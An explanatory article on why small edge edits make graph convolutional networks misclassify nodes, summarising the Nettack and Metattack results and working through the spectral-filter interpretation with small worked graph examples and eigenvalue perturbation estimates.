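# Why small edge changes mislead graph convolutional networks: the spectral-filter explanation and its evidence

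## What a graph convolutional network does and how edge edits attack it

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) with links between pairs of them (edges). It classifies each node by mixing that node's data with its neighbours' data. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the design, which has since become the usual target in research on attacks against graph networks. An attacker adds or deletes a few edges, and the network puts nodes in the wrong class. Some researchers give a spectral explanation for these errors. They treat the mixing as a filter, similar to an audio filter that passes low notes and damps high ones, and attribute the errors to damage to that filter.

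### Classifying papers in a citation network

The standard test bed is Cora, a collection of 2,708 machine-learning papers. Each paper is a node, and an edge joins two papers when either cites the other. Cora has about 5,300 edges, but the exact count varies by version. Kipf and Welling list 5,429, while *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs Based on Local Label Distributions* (2018) lists 5,278, so "5% of the edges" is not quite the same number in every study. Each paper also has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains. These features form the matrix X, with one row per paper and one column per word.

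Every paper belongs to one of seven topics. In node classification, the network trains on the topics of a few papers and predicts the rest. The usual setup comes from *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (2016), with 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in all, and 1,000 others for testing. Kipf and Welling used a further 500 papers to tune the network's settings. The test papers are in the graph throughout training, with their words and links, and only their topics are hidden. So anyone who edits a test paper's links before training also edits the training data.

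In this setup Kipf and Welling reached 81.5% accuracy on Cora. Much of a GCN's accuracy comes from the edges. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports about 80% accuracy for a two-layer GCN and 56% for an ordinary two-layer network that uses only the features. The edges help because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic (homophily), so a paper's neighbours are evidence about its class, and a false edge adds false evidence.

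### What one layer computes, and why two layers reach two steps

A layer replaces each node's numbers with a weighted sum of its own numbers and its neighbours' numbers, then passes the result through learned weights. People call this message passing, since each node in effect sends its row of numbers along its edges and adds up whatever arrives. In symbols, a layer computes

$$H_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(S\,H\,W).$$

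Here H holds one row per node (at the start, H is X), W is a matrix of learned weights, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. S is the propagation matrix, which holds the mixing weights. If node i has $d_i$ edges, then

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}$$

when an edge joins i and j or when i = j, and zero otherwise. The "+1" comes from a self-loop, an extra link from each node to itself, which keeps a node's own features in the mix. Kipf and Welling arrived at S by simplifying a filter on graph frequencies.

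For a paper with three links, its own features get weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other link gets 1/√(4·2), about 0.35, and a neighbour with 15 links gets 1/√(4·16), or 0.125. The neighbour with one link therefore counts nearly three times as much as the one with 15, and more than the paper itself. If an attacker gives the paper a fourth link, the new neighbour's features are added, the paper's own weight drops to 1/5, and the weights of its old neighbours shrink too.

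The usual GCN has two layers:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(S\,\mathrm{ReLU}(S X W_0)\,W_1\big).$$

Softmax turns each node's final row into class probabilities, and the network predicts the most probable class. Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ so that the labelled papers get high probability on their true topics. Training does not change S, which is computed from the graph, so editing the graph's edges changes S directly.

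Suppose paper A is linked to B and B is linked to C, but A and C are not linked. After one layer, B's row contains some information about C's words. The second layer mixes B's row into A's, so C affects A's predicted topic. Papers more than two steps from A have no effect on it. Without the ReLU, C's influence on A is the (A, C) entry of S², which is zero for any pair more than two steps apart. An attacker can therefore change A's label without altering A's text or any of A's links.

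### Kinds of attack

A structural attack changes edges and leaves features alone. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) writes an attack as a search for the graph that most increases the network's loss:

$$\max_{G' \in B(G,\Delta)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G')\big).$$

The network f has weights θ. The attacker has a budget Δ, which papers give as either a number of edges or a share of the graph's edges. B(G, Δ) is the set of graphs the attacker can make from G with at most Δ edge edits.

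In an evasion attack, the attacker edits the graph after training, so the weights θ stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the network trains on the edited graph G', so θ depends on the edits. Poisoning is harder because the attacker must work out what weights training will produce to judge whether an edit helps.

Attacks also differ in their target and in what the attacker knows. Some aim to make the network misclassify a single node, such as an account chosen by a fraudster, and others aim to lower overall accuracy. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the network, and trains a substitute, called a surrogate, to plan the edits. A black-box attacker sees at most the network's predictions.

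Real attackers would find it hard to edit existing links. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, call it generally infeasible in social and citation networks, and they study attackers who add new nodes instead, such as fake accounts. The attacks below assume a stronger attacker who can edit existing links, so they are a better guide to the worst case than to everyday risk.

### Nettack: one node at a time

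Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, presented Nettack, which targets a single node. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, so the output is softmax(S²XW), with a single weight matrix W. The attacker trains the surrogate on the clean graph and then freezes W. XW is then a fixed table of class scores with one row per node, and the target's scores are its row of S² multiplied by that table. In the surrogate, an edge edit can therefore change the target's scores only by changing the target's row of S².

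For a target v with original class c₀, Nettack scores each possible edit by

$$\max_{c \neq c_0}\,[S'^2XW]_{vc} - [S'^2XW]_{vc_0},$$

where S' is the propagation matrix after the edit. A positive score means that the surrogate now gets the node wrong. Nettack scores every permitted edge flip, makes the best one, and repeats until the budget runs out. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of S² in constant time, and this is what makes the search affordable. They also checked the obvious shortcut of following the gradient, and found that it often misjudged an edit's effect and sometimes got the sign wrong. A gradient describes tiny changes, and an edge is either there or not.

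Nettack can flip features by the same method. It rejects edge edits that would noticeably shift the graph's degree distribution (how many nodes have one link, two links and so on). It may edit the target node itself in a direct attack, but only other nodes in an influencer attack.

Zügner and colleagues ran their main experiment on Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. They made five random splits with 20% of the nodes labelled. In each split they picked 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten it classified most confidently, the ten it classified least confidently and twenty at random. The budget for each target was its degree plus two. They trained a GCN on the edited graph, so this was a poisoning attack. The GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly on the clean graph and 1% after direct attacks. It classified 61% correctly after random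 edges were added from the target to nodes of other classes, and 67% after influencer attacks.

The 1% figure does not isolate the effect of edge edits, because the GCN runs appear to combine them with feature edits. DeepWalk gives a cleaner measure because it ignores features and describes nodes by random walks along the edges. The attack on it could only edit edges, and accuracy on the targets fell from 82% to 2%. The budget of degree plus two is tiny next to 7,981 edges but large for a single paper. A paper with three links may undergo five edits, enough to replace its whole neighbourhood. If the network then misclassifies the paper, it does so without most of its original evidence about it.

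Much smaller budgets still do harm. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), a single Nettack edge edit after training made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of selected Cora nodes that it had previously classified correctly.

### Metattack: overall accuracy

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, went after overall accuracy, and they faced the poisoning problem directly. Their attack, Metattack, treats the graph as a setting of the training process, much as one might treat the learning rate. The attacker trains the same kind of linear surrogate for 100 steps of gradient descent, then differentiates back through all 100 steps to see how the loss after training depends on each entry of the adjacency matrix (the table with $a_{uv}$ = 1 where an edge joins u and v, and 0 elsewhere). This derivative is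 the meta-gradient. The score for flipping a pair is

$$(1 - 2a_{uv})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{uv}}.$$

The bracketed term reverses the sign for existing edges because the attacker can only remove them. Metattack flips the permitted pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from scratch on the edited graph, and repeats. The attacker does not know the test labels either, so the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions in their place.

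Zügner and Günnemann tested this with 10% of the nodes labelled, using five splits and training the victim ten times per attack. With 5% of Cora-ML's edges changed, about 400 edits, the GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5%. It rose from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer, another citation network, which is worse than a simple classifier that ignores the links, and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. The effect on Cora-ML is milder than Nettack's, but the attacker here has only roughly one edit for every seven nodes.

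About 81% of the attack's edits on Cora-ML were insertions, and insertions between different classes made up 71% of all edits. This fits the homophily explanation, in which false links carry evidence from the wrong topic. But crossing a class boundary does not seem to be enough to make an edge destructive. Zügner and Günnemann also ran a baseline called DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"), which uses all the true labels to delete random edges within classes and insert random edges between them. It raised the error only to 18.0%. Some of the gap between DICE and the attack may come from DICE's smaller share of insertions, since it chooses between inserting and deleting at random. The edges the attack inserted also showed no clear pattern in path length, centrality or degree. Zügner and Günnemann left open what makes an edge destructive, and the spectral explanation is one candidate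 answer.

They also poisoned Cora-ML more heavily, changing 25% of the edges, and swapped weights between the networks trained on the clean and poisoned graphs. Weights from the clean graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. Weights from the poisoned graph scored only 52%, even on the clean graph. Metattack had done its damage during training, by leading the network to bad weights, and any explanation of why edge changes mislead the network has to account for this.

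### The spectral explanation as three claims

Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, state the spectral explanation directly and build an attack on it. A graph signal assigns one number to each node, as the column of X for a single word does. Any such signal can be split into components that vary gently across the edges and components that vary sharply. Multiplying by S preserves some of these components and shrinks others, so S acts as a filter. The explanation makes three linked claims: an edge edit changes the filter, the changed filter changes the node representations (the rows of numbers that the network computes for the nodes), and those changes produce wrong labels.

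An edit changes the filter almost by definition, because S is made from the edges. The size of the change and the components it affects can be calculated. It is much less certain that a change in the representations will change the labels. Kohli and Sikdar point out that even a large change in a node's outputs has no effect on its label if the ranking of the classes stays the same. For example, if the correct topic falls from 90% to 50% and no other topic overtakes it, the label doesn't change. Poisoning adds a further complication because the edits can also act through training. In the weight-swapping test, a heavily edited graph did little harm to a network with clean weights, so the changes to the filter mattered mainly through their effect on training. An experiment that holds the weights fixed cannot detect this effect, and one that retrains the network cannot by itself show whether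 the wrong labels come from the new filter or the new weights.

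## How to write a GCN layer as a filter on graph frequencies

The spectral explanation starts from the claim that editing an edge changes a filter, so we need an explicit formula for that filter to test the explanation. An audio filter uses a Fourier transform to split a recording into sine waves, multiplies each wave by a number and adds the results. A graph filter does the same with a different set of basic patterns, which come from a matrix called the graph's Laplacian.

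### Smooth and rough signals

With self-loops included, the Laplacian is L = I − S, where I is the identity matrix. For a signal x, the value of Lx at each node is the node's own value minus the weighted sum that S computes there. An eigenvector of L is a signal u that L only rescales, so Lu = λu, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. L is symmetric, so for a graph with n nodes it has n eigenvectors of length one, all at right angles to each other. If U is the matrix with these eigenvectors as columns, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues, then L = UΛUᵀ.

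The graph Fourier transform of a signal x is Uᵀx. Each entry is the dot product of x with one eigenvector and measures how much of that eigenvector x contains. Multiplying Uᵀx by U gives x back.

The eigenvalues act as frequencies because of an identity that holds for every signal:

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} \left(\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i+1}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j+1}}\right)^2 .$$

If x is an eigenvector of length one, the left side equals λ, so λ is the sum of the squared differences across all the edges. When λ is small, the two ends of each edge have nearly the same value (after the division by degree) and the signal is smooth, whereas a large λ means that the signal jumps across many edges. λ cannot be negative, and it is zero only when the differences are all zero.

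Take three nodes in a row, with the middle one linked to both ends. This graph has three frequencies:

| λ | Pattern on the three nodes | Effect of multiplying by S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41, 1.73, 1.41 | Unchanged |
| 1/2 | 1, 0, −1 | Halved |
| 7/6 | 1.73, −2.83, 1.73 | Divided by 6, with the sign reversed |

The values in the smoothest pattern are proportional to √(d+1), so the middle node has a larger value because it has more links. A signal of 1 on every node is therefore not quite a zero-frequency signal here, and S turns it into 0.91, 1.15, 0.91. "Smooth" means that the values are equal after scaling by degree. The unscaled values are equal only when all the nodes have the same number of links.

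### From a general filter to the GCN

A spectral filter multiplies each frequency component of a signal by g(λ), where g is the filter's frequency response:

$$y = U\,g(\Lambda)\,U^\top x.$$

Uᵀ first splits the signal into components, then g(Λ) rescales them and U recombines them. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016) built a neural network from such filters, and Kipf and Welling simplified it to get the GCN. Both groups started from the Laplacian without self-loops, L = I − N, where N holds 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each edge and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of L lie between 0 and 2.

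The most general filter has a free multiplier for every eigenvalue. On Cora, the model would have to learn 2,708 multipliers, and the eigenvector matrix U has about 7.3 million entries. One node's output can also depend on every other node in the graph, however distant.

Defferrard and colleagues avoided both problems by making g a polynomial:

$$g(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \theta_1\lambda + \dots + \theta_K\lambda^K .$$

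Since UΛᵏUᵀ = Lᵏ, the filter becomes θ₀I + θ₁L + … + θ_K Lᴷ, which can be computed without eigenvectors. Applying it takes K multiplications by L, which has non-zero entries only on the diagonal and at the edges, so the number of operations grows with the number of edges rather than with n². The filter is also local, because each node's output depends only on nodes at most K steps away, just as S² uses only nodes at most two steps away.

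In practice they wrote the polynomial in terms of Chebyshev polynomials instead of plain powers. These begin with T₀(x) = 1 and T₁(x) = x, and each later one follows from the two before it:

$$T_k(x) = 2x\,T_{k-1}(x) - T_{k-2}(x).$$

The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 2 is T₂(x) = 2x² − 1. Between −1 and 1, the values of Chebyshev polynomials stay between −1 and 1, which keeps the calculation numerically stable. To use them, one first rescales the eigenvalues to that range by replacing L with 2L/λ_max − I, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. This adds no new filters, since every polynomial of degree K can be written as a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials up to T_K. Defferrard and colleagues stop their sum at K − 1 and Kipf and Welling stop at K, so the same K reaches one edge further in Kipf and Welling's paper. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, Defferrard and colleagues'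 network scored 99.14%, against 99.33% for an ordinary convolutional network.

Kipf and Welling cut the sum off after T₁ and set λ_max to 2, expecting the learned weights to absorb the error. The rescaled Laplacian is then L − I = −N, and the filter is

$$\theta_0 x - \theta_1 N x.$$

Next they set θ₁ = −θ₀ to guard against overfitting. That leaves a single parameter in θ(I + N)x, whose response is θ(2 − λ). With θ = 1, this filter doubles the smoothest component, so six layers would multiply it by 64. Their last change, which they called the renormalization trick, was meant to stop that growth. It replaced I + N with S, which is computed by adding self-loops to the graph before normalising.

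This last step changes the filter rather than approximating the one before it. If every node has d links, S has the same eigenvectors as N, and adding self-loops multiplies each λ by d/(d + 1). On an irregular graph such as Cora, the eigenvectors change as well, so S filters a slightly different set of patterns. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that the GCN is not a first-order Chebyshev filter because its coefficients differ from those they take such a filter to have. That seems too strong for I + N, since a Chebyshev sum can have any coefficients and Kipf and Welling picked one pair. But *Position* is right that spectral theory does not single out this pair or the self-loops.

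The case for S was its accuracy. Kipf and Welling tried the filter from each stage of the derivation in a two-layer network and averaged 100 runs (Pubmed is a third citation network, with 19,717 papers):

| Filter in each layer | Response | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, K = 3 | Learned cubic | 79.5% | 69.8% | 74.4% |
| Chebyshev, K = 2 | Learned quadratic | 81.2% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
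| First order, two parameters | Learned straight line | 80.0% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| I + N | 2 − λ, no self-loops | 79.2% | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| S | 1 − λ, with self-loops | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| N | 1 − λ, no self-loops | 80.5% | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| No mixing | 1 | 55.1% | 46.5% | 71.4% |

S performed best on all three datasets, but not by much. On Cora, the six filters are within 2.3 points of each other, far less than the loss from dropping the mixing. On Pubmed, the choice of filter matters about as much as whether one is used at all.

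### Why researchers call it low-pass

In terms of the Laplacian with self-loops, S = I − L, so S multiplies the component at frequency λ by 1 − λ. Without a ReLU between the layers, K layers multiply by S a total of K times, and their combined response is

$$g(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)^K .$$

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced a classifier called Simple Graph Convolution (SGC) in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*. It computes softmax(SᴷXW), the same form as Nettack's surrogate but with K layers instead of two.

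With two layers, a smooth component at λ = 0.1 keeps 81% of its size, while rougher components at λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9 keep 25% and 1%. With ten layers, even the component at λ = 0.1 keeps only 35%. In a connected graph, only the pattern at λ = 0 remains as more layers are added, and its value at each node depends only on the node's degree, not its topic. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers.

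*Simplified Graph Convolution with Heterophily* (2022) gives the usual reason for calling SGC low-pass, which is that it weakens high frequencies more than low ones. This is true only up to λ = 1, where the response 1 − λ reaches zero. Above that, the response is negative, so a single layer reverses the component's sign, and the response's magnitude grows again as λ rises. With an even number of layers, the sign is restored, but the magnitude still grows above λ = 1.

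Self-loops weaken the filter's response to the roughest patterns. Wu and colleagues proved that they lower the largest eigenvalue, which falls from 2 to about 1.5 on Cora. At λ = 2 the response of N is −1, so without self-loops the roughest pattern would pass at full strength. Wu and colleagues conclude that lowering the eigenvalue removes the effect of the negative coefficients, but this slightly overstates the result. At λ = 1.5 one layer still multiplies a component by −0.5, and two layers multiply it by 0.25. Two layers also multiply a component at λ = 0.5 by 0.25, so a two-layer GCN scales Cora's roughest pattern and a fairly smooth one by the same factor.

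Self-loops don't always lower the top eigenvalue that far. Consider a graph with two groups of ten nodes, where each node is connected to every node in the other group and to none in its own. A signal of +1 on one group and −1 on the other has λ = 20/11, or about 1.82. This is the highest frequency on the graph, yet two layers keep 67% of the signal. Whether a GCN acts as a low-pass filter therefore depends on the graph's eigenvalues as well as on the formula.

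The sign reversal can also be explained as gradient descent with too long a step. *Interpreting and Unifying Graph Neural Networks with An Optimization Framework* (2021) presents the GCN's mixing as a way of minimising the sum of squared differences across edges. Half of that sum is ½xᵀLx, and its gradient is Lx, so one step of gradient descent with step size 1 takes x to x − Lx, which is Sx. Each round of mixing moves the signal towards smoothness, but for components with λ above 1 the step overshoots zero and reverses their sign.

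Notation differs between papers, which can cause mistakes. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020) uses λ for an eigenvalue of S, which is written μ = 1 − λ above. In the paper's notation, the smoothest signals therefore have the largest eigenvalue, 1, rather than the smallest. Lin and colleagues define frequency with the Laplacian without self-loops, although the network they attack mixes with S, so their eigenvalues are closely related to the network's but not equal to them.

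### Two triangles by hand

Six nodes form two separate triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. Every node has two links, so every non-zero entry of S is 1/√(3·3) = 1/3:

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by S replaces each node's value with the average over its triangle. This leaves a signal unchanged if it is constant on each triangle, so such signals have μ = 1. There are two independent ones, one for each triangle. Signals that sum to zero on each triangle become zero everywhere, so they have μ = 0, and there are four independent ones. S therefore has eigenvalues 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the graph's frequencies (with self-loops) are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.

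Suppose the two triangles represent different topics, and the signal is +1 on the first and −1 on the second. Node 1 gets (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, node 4 gets −1, and the signal stays the same through any number of layers. Although it takes two opposite values, it has λ = 0, the smoothest a signal can be, because no edge joins a +1 to a −1. If we added even one edge between the triangles, the signal would no longer pass through unchanged.

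Real features are noisier. Suppose the values are (3, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1), so that one paper uses a word heavily and its two neighbours never use it. This signal is the sum of two parts:

$$(1,1,1,-1,-1,-1) + (2,-1,-1,0,0,0).$$

The left part, which has λ = 0, indicates the topic. A single layer removes the right part, which has λ = 1. This leaves all three papers in the first triangle with the value 1, so a classifier can distinguish the topics using this word alone.

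The same signal shows what the self-loops do. Without them, the right part has λ = 1.5, so N halves it and reverses its signs, giving (−1, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0). The filter I + N halves the right part without reversing its signs, but also doubles the part that carries the topic.

The triangles also show that the choice of eigenvectors can be arbitrary. At λ = 0, we could choose one eigenvector for each triangle, constant there and zero on the other, or we could choose one with the same value on both triangles and one with opposite values on the two. The topic signal has Fourier coefficients √3 and −√3 in the first case, and 0 and √6 in the second. Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, point out that a graph determines its eigenspaces (each the set of all signals that share an eigenvalue) but not the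 eigenvectors inside them. The filter's output is the same for either choice as long as equal eigenvalues get equal multipliers. A function g(λ) guarantees this, but a filter with a free multiplier for each eigenvector does not.

### Filtering and neighbour mixing are the same operation

Averaging the values in each triangle gives the answer to the triangle calculation without using frequencies. Polynomial filters in general can also be computed without them. A polynomial filter of order K is a weighted sum of I, L, L² and so on up to Lᴷ, and each multiplication by L mixes every node's value with its neighbours' values once more. Vasileiou and colleagues state that each degree of the polynomial corresponds to one step of message passing. Jiang and colleagues add that on a fixed graph with n distinct eigenvalues, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can reproduce any filter exactly. Any filter on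 such a graph can therefore be computed by mixing neighbours' values, though it may take thousands of steps.

Suppose an attacker links a paper on genetics to one on robotics, and the GCN then misclassifies the genetics paper. We could say that the robotics paper's words were included in the average, or that the new edge disturbed the filter. Both describe the same change to S in different coordinates, so the disturbed filter is not a cause separate from the changed average. The frequency view adds to the explanation only if it predicts something we couldn't learn by looking at the neighbours, such as which of two false edges will do more harm.

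Some critics doubt that the graph frequencies mean much. In sound or images, frequency is tied to shifting a signal, and a sine wave keeps its frequency when shifted. Jiang and colleagues object that a general graph has no such shift, so its eigenvectors lack the properties that make Fourier analysis powerful. In a 2025 paper whose title begins with "Position", Guo, Tang and colleagues argue more mildly that graph networks of this type owe less of their success to the Fourier basis than people assumed.

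The derivation needs only the identity that makes λ a sum of squared differences, which holds on every graph. It does not use shifts, so the point about shifts does not affect it, though that point is correct and is a good reason not to carry intuitions over from audio. Readers who dislike the word "frequency" can substitute "roughness across edges" throughout without losing anything.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that spectral theory cannot show that a GCN is low-pass. They are right that a smaller top eigenvalue does not by itself determine how strongly a filter passes each component. However, the response 1 − λ, which follows directly from S = I − L, gives that strength. They instead define frequency along the number of mixing steps, treating X, SX, S²X and so on as if they were moments in time. Under this definition, adding a signal to its once-mixed version is a low-pass operation.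 But this frequency describes change from one step to the next, not from one node to its neighbour, so it cannot show which patterns on the graph survive.

Vasileiou and colleagues accept the equivalence but find the spectral view better for some questions. It compactly describes smoothing in deep networks, bottlenecks where few edges join large parts of a graph, and communities, of which the triangles are a small example. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the graph, which no single neighbourhood shows.

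### What the ReLU and the learned weights do

The response (1 − λ)ᴷ describes only the mixing across nodes. The learned weights W act on the columns of the feature matrix, so they combine whole signals into new ones. In a linear network, every signal gets the same response regardless of W, but W sets how much each filtered signal contributes to the output. A component that the filter has cut to a quarter of its size can still determine a label if the weights on it are large.

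The ReLU can add frequencies that are missing from a signal, which no linear filter can do. A linear filter only rescales each frequency component, so a component that is zero stays zero. In the earlier example of three nodes in a row, the signal (1, 0, −1) consists purely of the component at λ = 1/2. Multiplying by S gives (½, 0, −½), which still has only that component. The ReLU then turns the −½ into 0, and the result, (½, 0, 0), contains all three of the graph's frequencies.

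It is possible to write a full layer in the frequency domain all the same. Martirosyan, Malitesta and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis*, do so by replacing the activation function σ (here the ReLU) with

$$\tau(Z) = U^\top \sigma(UZ).$$

This transforms back to the nodes, applies σ there, and returns to frequencies. Each output frequency can now depend on all the input frequencies, so no single curve g(λ) describes the layer's response. However, the ReLU does not increase the difference between two inputs in either domain.

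Dong, Soga and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Are More than Filters*, tested how well a GCN can learn to move a signal from one range of frequencies to another. They averaged the Laplacian eigenvectors from one range to make the input, averaged those from another to make the target, and trained a GCN to turn the input into the target. On a co-authorship network of computer scientists, the trained GCN produced high frequencies from a purely low-frequency input, and low frequencies from a high-frequency one. The output's spread over the frequencies closely followed the target's. Because they measured frequency without self-loops and a standard GCN includes them, a little leakage between frequencies would occur even without a ReLU, but it could hardly produce so close a match.

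The experiment shows what a GCN can learn when the target requires it, but the ReLU may matter little when a GCN sorts papers by topic. Wu and colleagues found that SGC, which has no ReLU, performed about as well as the GCN on citation networks. The response (1 − λ)ᴷ is exact for SGC and for Nettack's surrogate, and it probably describes a trained GCN fairly well on citation networks. It is less reliable where the labels follow rough patterns, because a GCN trained on them may use the ReLU to rebuild what the filter removed.

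## How to calculate what an edge edit does to the filter

S depends only on the edges, so knowing the edit is enough to calculate the new matrix, S′, exactly. The filter change E is the new filter matrix minus the old one, which for a single layer is S′ − S. Its entries show which nodes' outputs change. Its effect on the frequencies is harder to calculate, because an edit can change the eigenvalues, the eigenvectors, or both.

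### Which entries of S change

Suppose an attacker adds an edge between nodes u and v. The entry S_uv becomes positive, but it isn't the only one that changes. Both nodes now have one more link, and every weight in their rows and columns depends on how many links they have:

| Entry | Before | After adding edge uv |
|---|---|---|
| u and v | 0 | 1/√((d_u+2)(d_v+2)) |
| u with itself | 1/(d_u+1) | 1/(d_u+2) |
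| u with an old neighbour j | 1/√((d_u+1)(d_j+1)) | 1/√((d_u+2)(d_j+1)) |

Row v changes in the same way, and the columns match the rows because S is symmetric. No other entries change. If the attacker deletes an edge instead, S_uv becomes zero and the remaining weights of u and v grow.

An added edge therefore changes 2(d_u + d_v + 2) entries. Papers in Cora have about four links on average, so a typical edit changes about 20 of the matrix's 7.3 million entries. After one layer, the edit can change only the outputs of u, v and their neighbours. After two layers, it can also change the outputs of nodes two steps from u or v.

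In *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021) add up the absolute changes in a node's row, with separate sums for its deleted, added and remaining edges. They leave out self-loops, so for a GCN we also have to add the change in the node's own weight. In the earlier example, a paper goes from three links to four. Suppose each of its neighbours, including the new one, also had three links before the edit. The changes in the paper's row then add up to 0.33, and almost 40% of that comes from weights that existed before the edit.

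### A quick estimate for the eigenvalues

An eigenvalue μ of S is the factor by which one layer multiplies the matching pattern. Computing the exact eigenvalues after an edit requires decomposing the whole matrix again, which is too slow for an attacker comparing millions of possible edits. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) uses a faster approximation from perturbation theory to attack DeepWalk. The paper's derivation leaves out self-loops, but it also works when they are included.

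Let Ã be the adjacency matrix with self-loops and D̃ the diagonal matrix with entries d_i + 1. Take an eigenvector x of S and divide each entry by √(d_i+1) to get a vector a. The entries of a are the degree-scaled values whose squared differences across edges define the frequency. This vector solves

$$\tilde A a = \mu \tilde D a,$$

a generalised eigenproblem, with D̃ where an ordinary eigenproblem has the identity matrix. In S, the degrees sit under square roots. Here, adding an edge just adds 1 to two entries of Ã and 1 to two entries of D̃.

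Now let every quantity change a little and drop the products of two changes:

$$\tilde A\,\Delta a + \Delta\tilde A\,a = \mu\tilde D\,\Delta a + \mu\,\Delta\tilde D\,a + \Delta\mu\,\tilde D a.$$

Multiply on the left by aᵀ. The two terms with Δa cancel, because aᵀÃ = μaᵀD̃. If a is scaled so that aᵀD̃a = 1, what remains is

$$\Delta\mu \approx \pm\big(2a_u a_v - \mu(a_u^2 + a_v^2)\big),$$

with a plus sign for an added edge and a minus sign for a deleted one.

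The term 2a_u a_v is the effect of the link itself. For a new edge, this term raises μ if the pattern has the same sign at both ends and lowers it if the signs differ. The term with μ comes from the degrees. More links mean smaller weights for u and v, which pulls μ towards zero. As a check, the smoothest pattern on a connected graph has μ = 1 and a_u = a_v, so the two terms cancel, as they should because the largest eigenvalue of S is always 1.

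In terms of frequency, the estimate for an added edge is

$$\Delta\lambda \approx (a_u - a_v)^2 - \lambda(a_u^2 + a_v^2).$$

The first part is the squared difference that the new edge adds to the pattern's roughness, and the rest corrects for the change in node degrees. Adding an edge between nodes where a smooth pattern has very different values therefore raises that pattern's frequency, so the GCN damps the pattern more.

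The scaling of a is easy to get wrong. Bojchevski and Günnemann leave it implicit. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) write it out in *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* by dividing the estimate by aᵀDa. However, both they and *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* describe one vector as solving both the ordinary and the generalised eigenvalue problems. The two problems generally have different eigenvectors, which agree up to scale only in special cases, such as when all nodes have the same degree. Code that puts the unit-length eigenvector x into the formula will give estimates that are too large.

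### Joining the two triangles

We can return to the two separate triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6, and add an edge between nodes 3 and 4. Before the edit, S has the eigenvalue 1 twice and the eigenvalue 0 four times. Because these eigenvalues repeat, we have to choose their eigenvectors before using the formula. If we choose one eigenvector for each triangle, the formula wrongly predicts that both eigenvalues of 1 fall by 0.111, when one of them has to stay at 1.

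*Perturbation bounds of eigenvalues of Hermitian matrices with block structures* (2010) gives the rule for an ordinary eigenproblem: restrict the change to the patterns that share the eigenvalue, and take the eigenvalues of the small matrix that results. For our generalised problem, the change is ΔÃ − μΔD̃, and the small matrix for the two triangle patterns is

$$\frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

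Its eigenvalues are 0, for the pattern with equal values on the two triangles, and −2/9, for the topic signal, which is +1 on one triangle and −1 on the other. The topic signal's scaled entries are ±1/√18, so the formula gives −2/18 − 2/18, a fall of 0.222. Using the unit-length eigenvector would have given a fall of 0.667.

The exact eigenvalues after the edit are 1, 0.860, 0.167, 0, 0 and −0.194:

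| Pattern | μ before | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value on both triangles | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite values on the two triangles | 1 | −0.222 | −0.140 |
| Nodes 3 and 4 stand out, same sign | 0 | +0.222 | +0.167 |
| Nodes 3 and 4 stand out, opposite signs | 0 | −0.222 | −0.194 |
| Two patterns that are zero at nodes 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate gets every direction right but exaggerates the sizes, most of all for the topic signal.

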